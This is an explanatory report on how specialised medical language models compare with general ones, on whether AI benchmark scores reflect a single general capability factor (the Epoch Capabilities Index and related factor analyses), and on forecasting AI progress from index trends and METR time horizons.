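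Earlier papers had reported bigger benefits, and Jeong and colleagues attribute some of the difference to prompts. Language models are sensitive to how a question is laid out, so a prompt that suits the medical version can make the original look worse than it is. When the researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately, much of the apparent benefit disappeared. They also suspect that the general models had already been trained on much of the same medical text.

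*BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from real clinical practice, likewise found that most medical models did worse than general ones. It attributes this to old base models and to training data taken mainly from research papers instead of patient records.

Newer medical models look better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ranked 61 models by win rate, which is roughly how often a model outscores the others across a set of medical benchmarks. A program can check the answers in one of its two benchmark sets, and language models grade the other, which is more open-ended.

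| Medical model | General model it came from | Checkable tasks: medical / general | Open-ended tasks: medical / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 / 0.321 | – |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 / 0.461 | – |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.552 / 0.500 | 0.476 / – |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 / 0.603 | 0.568 / 0.516 |

The MedGemma results are the clearest sign that medical training can help. Baichuan-M2 is a less fair comparison because it is a reasoning model and the model it came from is not. The paper gives two sets of figures for another medical model, AntAngelMed, and they put the benefit at either 0.035 or 0.002.

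Warner and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, the practice Jeong and colleagues warn about, so some of these gains may be overstated. But the Baichuan models did best on open-ended tasks, where there is more to learn than facts from papers. None of the medical models matched GPT-5.2, which had a win rate of 0.639 on those tasks.

### One hospital's own records

The strongest case for specialisation comes from data that general models have never seen. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained Lang1, a family of small models, on 80 billion tokens of patient records from the NYU Langone hospital system, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. Four of the researchers also worked on the study that found general models ahead of OpenEvidence, so they are unlikely to be biased towards either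 side.

The tasks were predictions a hospital needs for planning: whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days or die within 30 days, how long a stay will last, which other illnesses to record, and whether an insurer will refuse a claim. Jiang and colleagues scored the models by AUROC. For readmission, this is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

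Without training on the tasks, both general and specialised models scored only 37 to 72 per cent on everything except predicting deaths. The researchers then trained the models on past cases with known outcomes. After this training, Lang1's 1-billion-parameter version beat general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same training by 3.6 to 6.8 percentage points. It beat models without this training, up to 671 times its size, by 1.7 to 23.7 points.

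Much of the largest advantage therefore seems to come from training on the task itself, which a general model can also receive. The hospital's records added a smaller but useful gain. The comparison also leaves out the most capable general models trained on the task, which might have closed the gap.

Lang1's abilities were broader than its origins suggest. Training it on several of the tasks together improved its results on others, an example of transfer, and it also worked well at a different health system. A hospital that wants to predict readmissions may get better results by training its model on other tasks as well.

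### When tuning is worth the money

An advantage built on public medical text may not last long. Jeong and colleagues mention that Llama 3, a general model with only 8 billion parameters, outperformed a 70-billion-parameter medical model released a year earlier, in 2023. The results for Baichuan-M2 are more mixed. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, scores slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 on checkable tasks (0.559 to 0.552) but well below it on open-ended ones (0.413 to 0.476).

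Specialised models seem to keep their advantage longer when they are trained on private records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that specialised models with only 345 million parameters substantially outperformed the general models of the time, when those were given only instructions and examples. Nearly three years later, Jiang and colleagues found much the same against far stronger general models. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't measure how long one advantage lasted. But training a new general model on more of the internet can't close the gap if the relevant facts are in a hospital's files.

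Computing may be a small part of a hospital's spending on training its own model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 read its whole 707-billion-token collection once, it would need about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 3,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at a realistic speed. At the $2 an hour that Warner and colleagues assume, that would cost about $6,000. Staff, failed attempts and preparing the records would probably cost far more. The hospital would also have to guard the finished model, because it can reveal parts of the patient records it was trained on.

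A company that sells a retrieval tool can keep up more cheaply by swapping in a newer language model and keeping its library, although it still has to check that the new combination gives safe advice. Hospitals with a prediction task, plenty of past cases and known outcomes have the best reason to train their own model. For general medical questions, it is sensible to start with a current general model, given good instructions and access to medical sources, and to pay for something more specialised only if it does better on the hospital's own cases.

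## What benchmark scores show about a general factor in AI models

Finding out whether AI abilities generally correlate takes scores from many models on many tests, like Spearman's table of school marks, rather than a contest between one medical tool and one general model. Developers and independent testers have run hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, and the scores correlate strongly. Depending on the models and tests, a single number for each model accounts for about half to nine-tenths of the variance. The reason for the correlation is much less clear, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and nearly all the models in these samples are systems of the same kind.

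### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a single scale of "general capability" built from 41 benchmarks. A plain average of scores would be unfair, since few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Old models usually have no scores on new benchmarks, and testers rarely run new models on old benchmarks that are too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

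The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is much like the Elo formula for chess, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^−0.97), or 72 per cent. The same calculation for other models, using capabilities published by Epoch AI, gives these expected scores:

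| Model | ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 80% | 97% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level more sharply, but it does little to distinguish between models that are much weaker or between those that are much stronger.

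The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale with two anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those models. The 15 per cent difference between their scores doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. The anchors have no margin of error, and the intervals for other models, such as 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, describe their position relative to the anchors.

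Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that have taken several benchmarks. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 80 per cent on the old benchmark and 20 per cent on the new one, so its ability is 13.9 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new one's. The new benchmark must therefore be 27.7 points harder. If a second model scores 50 per cent on the new benchmark, it should score about 94 per cent on the old one, even if nobody has tested it there. Epoch's software makes these comparisons for all the models and benchmarks at once, without using release dates, developers or computing power.

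### How well one number fits

Evidence for a general factor has to come from how closely the formula's predicted scores match the real ones, rather than from the index itself, because the formula gives every model a single capability whether or not such a thing exists. The predictions explained an average of 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the same scores were also used to estimate the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

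Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models on each benchmark. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics, coding and reasoning were separate abilities, correlations between categories should have been far lower than those within them. The individual correlations are unreliable, though, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. Two random orderings of five models correlate at 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

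Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variance, a share similar to that in human mental tests. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

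Epoch then used parallel analysis to compare the other components with those that appear in random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than chance would produce. Benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office tasks, had positive weights on the second component, while benchmarks of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

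Newer models still show some of this pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes additional indices for software engineering and mathematics. These keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimate models' capabilities using only scores from one subject. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently been above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however, the gap in mathematics was less than one point. That is tiny compared with the 36 points of general progress in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

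### One factor or three?

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models, and 21 of the 29 models came from three companies.

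Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024, but many of the models were slight variations on one another, so they weren't independent data points. The researchers removed models with similar scores, similar names or the same number of parameters as a similarly named model, which left 591. Larger samples selected with looser rules gave similar results. The researchers had expected four separate abilities beneath the general one, but a statistical model with that structure didn't work. The version that worked had one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

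Two more analyses found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used 156 models and ten popular benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on this factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance, though up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

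| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 66%, plus a smaller factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | First component, 90% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The formula for equally correlated tests implies that the first principal component of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks accounts for at least 58 per cent of the variance. Their three factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. The same scores therefore contain a strong general factor and three narrower ones, and which to report is partly a matter of taste. For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, the minimum is 75 per cent, the same as the share that Haznitrama and colleagues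 found. Ilić and Gignac's own figure is lower because their method assigned some of the shared variance to the factor for knowledge and reading.

The number of factors also depends on which models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method that rates tasks on 18 predefined abilities, points out that an ability shared by every model cannot appear as a factor, because nobody can correlate scores that do not vary. For example, almost all current models write grammatical English, so grammar will not emerge as a factor however much the tests depend on it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. A one-factor result therefore means that today's models differ mainly in one way, not that they have only one ability.

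The ADeLe Team also thinks that such uneven performance is inconsistent with models having only one to three abilities. But when one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, the remaining quarter is enough for a model to be excellent at programming and mediocre at chess.

Test scores correlate at an average of 0.73 across AI models and about 0.45 to 0.50 across people. Part of this difference is measurement error, which lowers correlations, so the difference alone is not enough to conclude that ability is more unified in models. Ilić and Gignac give a typical reliability of 0.97 for their AI tests and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. Dividing each correlation by the reliability of the tests estimates what it would be without error. This raises the models' average from 0.73 to about 0.75 and the human average from about 0.48 to 0.61, which closes almost half of the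 gap.

The models' tests were also more alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their general factor intelligence. They thought it might instead reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training, because models learn from enormous amounts of text.

### Newer models are better at everything

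Release dates can produce a general factor even when no ability helps with any other. For example, two models released in one year might score 10 and 20 on mathematics, and 20 and 10 on coding. Two models released in a later year might score 60 and 70 on mathematics, and 70 and 60 on coding. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, so the correlation between the scores is −1, but across all four models it is +0.92.

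Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years will tend to correlate for this reason. Its scores for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Another of Epoch's benchmarks, which tests how well models follow long stories, includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

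Krakauer measured how much of the general factor comes from release dates. The data covered 19 models scored on five benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. Krakauer then subtracted the score that a straight-line trend would predict for each model's date, leaving how much better or worse the model was than others of its time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71.

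So a model that is better than its contemporaries at one thing is usually better at others too. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not every version. Companies that release models in the same month can have very different budgets, and a larger training run may improve many skills separately. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. In Burnell and colleagues' data, model size (on a logarithmic scale) correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling.

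Size is a common cause in one sense, since many scores rise when developers increase it. But it is a cause outside the model, like the free time that lets some people practise both chess and the piano. The rise in scores therefore does not show that a single ability inside the model produces them all.

Overlapping training data raise a similar problem. Most language models learn from much the same parts of the internet. If their training data were identical, the data could not explain why some models are better than others. But a model that has learned from more or cleaner text than another may know more about history, law and medicine, even if knowledge of one subject doesn't help with the others. In Thomson's theory, this would be a large stock of shared bonds.

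Developers also prepare their models for the same benchmarks. Again, this creates correlations between scores only if some developers prepare more than others. If a developer collects practice material for all the popular tests, its model's scores will rise on all of them, but the model's advantage may disappear on a test that nobody prepared for. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index overstates those models' general ability.

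Subtracting the trend over release dates can also remove too much, because if models have become generally more capable since 2019, most of that improvement will be part of the trend. The 77 per cent describes differences between models of similar age and doesn't show whether progress over time has been general.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then began to fall as developers adopted different designs. To show this, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science:

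| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. In Krakauer's interpretation, models that work through long chains of reasoning pulled ahead in difficult mathematics and science, while others remained strong at recalling knowledge. But even if the figures are right, the general factor would have weakened only to roughly its strength in humans, because an average correlation of 0.43 is close to that between human mental tests.

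Four models are too few to establish even that. To check the results for earlier periods, Krakauer repeated the analysis on scores shuffled to remove any real correlation. With seven models and four benchmarks, about 5 per cent of the shuffles gave a first component that explained at least 64 per cent of the variance. This would happen more often with four models, so the 64 per cent figure is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. Krakauer accepts that a second factor in this period is unconfirmed.

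Krakauer puts more weight on the change between the second and third periods. With the science benchmark included and seven models in each period, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Each period lasted about a year or less, so release dates should have little effect. Krakauer concludes that the decline reflects real differences in design.

Range restriction could explain the decline just as well. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and as models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores have less room to differ. The two shares of variance correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. If the spread of scores on one test halves, a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.72 under the usual formula, which would account for almost all of the decline. To find out whether models have really become more specialised,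 researchers would need to test both generations on benchmarks hard enough for the newer one.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation was −0.24, and seven of the ten correlations were negative. Krakauer takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, such as between knowledge and coding. But Walker and Caddigan criticised this method in studies of athletes. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the method gives an average of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs.

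The pattern among the remainders may still reflect real clusters of abilities, like the sprints and throws in the decathlon. School arithmetic stayed positively correlated with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science.

Burnell and colleagues' data provide better evidence of a trade-off. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). This makes sense, because such training teaches a model to write helpful answers instead of continuing whatever text it receives. Some abilities can therefore move in opposite directions, even though larger models tend to be better at all of them.

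### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, which developers have to improve separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay to develop all of those abilities.

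The deep world resembles Spearman's common cause, while the contingent world is closer to the biologists' Y model. If developers' total budgets vary more than the way they split them, a strong general factor will appear even without transfer between skills. A developer with unusual priorities will then stand out on a second component.

Epoch treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is stronger evidence, since companies would hardly pay for practice in one industry after another if general training were enough. But the spending would also make sense if specialised practice improved other skills.

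AI systems have included both specialists and generalists. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could only play Go. A few years later, language models trained to predict text from the web overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Given that result and the mathematical proof that combined number theory with geometry, it would be surprising if skills did not transfer at all. The truth is probably somewhere between fully separate skills and a single general ability, so the useful question is how much improving one skill improves the others.

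Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared them for, and seeing whether the results correlate with general capability. This is hard to do because outsiders do not know what was in the training data. People also tend to publicise new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so well-known benchmarks are not a fair sample of unusual tasks.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by adapting three psychological tests for ten models. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking twice in the same place. In another, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The third is Raven's matrices, in which it completes a pattern of shapes. Overall results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But when the models had to solve the matrices from images,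 the correlation was only 0.09.

That low figure might mean that visual reasoning is a separate ability that ordinary benchmarks mostly miss. Image-based matrix scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both tests. But the sample is too small to be sure, because with ten models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

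Most developers have probably neglected chess too, and GPT-5.5's poor results at it favour the contingent explanation. The best models of late 2026 play much better, which may be because they reason better or because they have had more practice at chess. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the developers did.

### What the samples leave out

All these analyses share a selection effect, because they include only systems that can attempt many different tests. To receive an ECI, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after adjustment. A chess engine such as Stockfish cannot meet this requirement, because it plays only chess and cannot read an exam question. Epoch AI also leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo-style ratings instead of scores between 0 and 1, so the engine's chess rating would not count either. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models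 may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains that benchmarks are made wider to discourage developers from building a system for a single task. But it also questions whether the systems with the best scores are the most general. A sample that excludes narrow systems cannot show whether all AI systems differ mainly in general ability.

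Adding specialists to a group of general models could turn a positive correlation between benchmarks negative. Suppose five general models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on chess, and each gets the same score on mathematics, so the correlation is +1. If we add a chess engine that scores 100 on chess and 0 on mathematics, and a mathematics program with the opposite scores, the correlation across all seven systems is −0.52.

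The effect is smaller with more tasks. If general models average 50 per cent on each of ten tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores on different tasks correlate at 0.75, the first component accounts for 78 per cent of the variance. If we add an equal number of specialists, split evenly across the tasks, that score 100 per cent on their own task and 0 on the other nine, the average correlation falls to 0.48 and the first component's share of the variance falls to 53 per cent.

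A general factor still appears in the second example because each specialist is the best at one task but among the worst at nine others, so a system that fails at history is more likely to fail at law too. The first component would mostly measure breadth, or whether a system can do a variety of tasks at all. It would be a very poor guide to which system is best at any task, since the winner on every task would be a specialist with one of the lowest total scores.

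The chess engine Stockfish can't take a history exam, so researchers have to choose whether to treat its score as missing or as zero. If they treat it as missing, Stockfish has no effect on most of the correlations. If they treat it as zero, they count an inability to take the test as a lack of knowledge, which is reasonable for a study of how useful a system is but less so for a study of how abilities are related.

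The general factor among language models can be real even though the analysis excludes narrow systems. Psychologists who study human *g* also test only one species, whose members have broadly similar brains. The AI results likewise describe differences among large, broadly trained models, the group most forecasters care about.

If the sample includes people as well as models, no single difficulty rating for each benchmark can fit both groups. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models do well on the science questions and struggle with the puzzles.

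One extension of the ECI deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done as an agent, and the kind of question answering found in older benchmarks. Each benchmark gives its own weight to each ability, so that

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ − d))

where the *x*s are abilities, the *a*s are weights, *d* is difficulty and the floor is the score from guessing. This version predicts scores it has not seen much better than a single scale does. On its estimates, the best models of August 2026 were ahead of human experts in scientific knowledge but behind them on abstract puzzles.

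The four abilities are much less certain than the single index, because only about 6 per cent of the possible scores exist. Different runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. But the raw scores also show that people and models have different strengths, so their order on a single scale depends on how many puzzles and how many science questions it contains.

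## Forecasting AI progress on a single scale

A forecaster can use a single number for each model without knowing why the models' abilities are correlated. If the best model's number has risen steadily, the forecaster can extend the trend to estimate the number for future models, then use a formula to convert that estimate into expected scores. Either step can fail, because the trend may change or a particular skill may improve more slowly than the overall number.

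### From a trend to a test score

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, or about 90 per cent faster. GPT-5 was the best model in August 2025, with an ECI of 150. Ten months later, the best model should have had an ECI of

150 + 15 × 10/12 = 162.5

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with an ECI of 162.5. The old pace of 8 points a year would have given a forecast of 156.7, which is below Fable 5's interval (159.3 to 165.8). Epoch had estimated the faster pace from models released by December 2025, so the forecast based on that pace did not use Fable 5's score. But this is only one successful forecast, and Epoch adjusts old scores slightly as new results come in.

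Another year of progress at 15 points a year would take the best model to 177.5 in June 2027. We could test this forecast on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, where Fable 5 should score 1/(1 + e^0.75), or 32 per cent, and the 2027 model 68 per cent. If progress fell back to 8 points a year, the 2027 model would score 51 per cent. The uncertainty about Fable 5's index matters less, since 3 points either way is about two and a half months of progress at the faster rate.

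The faster pace may not apply to everything. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, although those data go back only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

### Time horizons

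The evaluation group METR uses a scale with more familiar units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, with *h* for the horizon and *t* for the time a person needs, the curve is

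chance of success = h / (h + t)

A model with a 12-hour horizon would then have a 50 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task, 80 per cent for a 3-hour task and 20 per cent for a 48-hour task. METR's actual curves can be steeper or shallower.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters extrapolate from their doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' computing budgets that it can't keep growing faster than the rest.

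Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, starts from a horizon of 87 hours. If that horizon doubled every month for seven months, it would reach 87 × 2⁷ = 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The analysis calls this unlikely. Over the same seven months, tenfold growth a year would give about 330 hours, and a doubling every seven months would give 174.

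The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software therefore can't necessarily do 12 hours of other kinds of work.

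### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Two more doublings would bring that to 20 hours. Cotra predicted 24 in case the trend had sped up, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. Less than two months later, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the software forecasts were much too conservative.

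That one measurement was weak evidence. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the figure of about 6.4 hours that Opus 4.6 would have had on the old trend of one doubling every seven months. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long a person would need instead of timing anyone. As Cotra points out, the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

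Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made forecasts for January 2026 eleven months in advance. Apollo compared six methods on past results from 38 models. Two predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or computing power. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component of several benchmarks or a rating based on which answers users preferred, and then used it to predict the benchmark score. Apollo chose a method that predicts the user rating from the release date and the benchmark score from that rating.

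For SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, it forecast 54 per cent for models with basic supporting software and 87 per cent for the best systems. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The forecast for the best systems was about six points too high, a respectable result for a year in which reasoning models changed how developers worked. Apollo had expected its forecasts to be too low, because its method did not account for models that spend longer thinking.

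The gap between the two forecasts is a reason for caution, however. Apollo expected the best systems to reach 90 per cent around March 2026 and basic ones in January 2028, so better tools and prompts were equivalent to 22 months of progress. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, Apollo expected models to match experts around December 2026, but its 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that the forecast is almost impossible to refute.

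Ho and colleagues found a close fit in December 2025, but this is weaker evidence than either forecast because it did not involve predicting unseen scores. The extension of the ECI with four abilities predicted unseen scores better than the single scale did, so one number leaves out information that helps predict them.

### Where real work departs from the index

The formula gives two models with the same ECI the same expected score on every benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same ECI, but when Epoch AI tested both on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap would normally require a difference of 9 ECI points, or about seven months of progress.

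None of the six models in the comparison met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against their own standard, so another organisation might have ranked the two models differently. This also limits the index, because an employer can't use it to work out which of two tied models will suit its work.

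Differences between tasks can be larger than differences between models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs and 25 per cent of attempts to write code that serves models to users. If both kinds of task take a person equally long, the simple formula above gives the agents a horizon about 11 times as long for monitoring training runs as for writing the serving code.

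OpenAI also estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. If each task is treated as taking three hours, the same formula gives a horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.6 hours in October. That is fast growth, roughly sixfold a year, but the horizons are far shorter than those METR measured on its software tasks.

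In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such company data with time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027, an influential scenario of rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

The gap matters less if it is stable. If horizons grow tenfold a year everywhere, a 33-fold gap means real work is about a year and a half behind the benchmarks, and a forecaster can move the predicted dates later by that much. Naam says the gap is growing. But researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve. That would make progress inside a company look slower than it is.

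### Does a point always mean the same amount?

On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like these. Such measures can usually put models in the right order. But a claim that progress has doubled in speed compares the sizes of the gaps between models, and those depend on choices made in building the scale.

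One of these choices is the curve that converts capability into scores. Suppose that the best models of three successive years score 50, 80 and 95 per cent on a benchmark. The two gains are 1.39 and 1.56 units on the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, so progress is speeding up, but they are 30 and 15 points on a straight line, so the yearly gain has halved. Lewis notes that a straight line with flat ends fitted Ho and colleagues' data about as well as the S-curve did, explaining 86.8 per cent of the variance compared with the S-curve's 86.4.

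Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem for the ECI, since averaging over many benchmarks preserves the broad shape of the trend. A bigger problem is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. The formula can allow for new benchmarks being harder or more sensitive, but only by assuming that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences in capability as earlier ones. Many of the new ones tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The acceleration in 2024 may therefore partly reflect a change in the tests.

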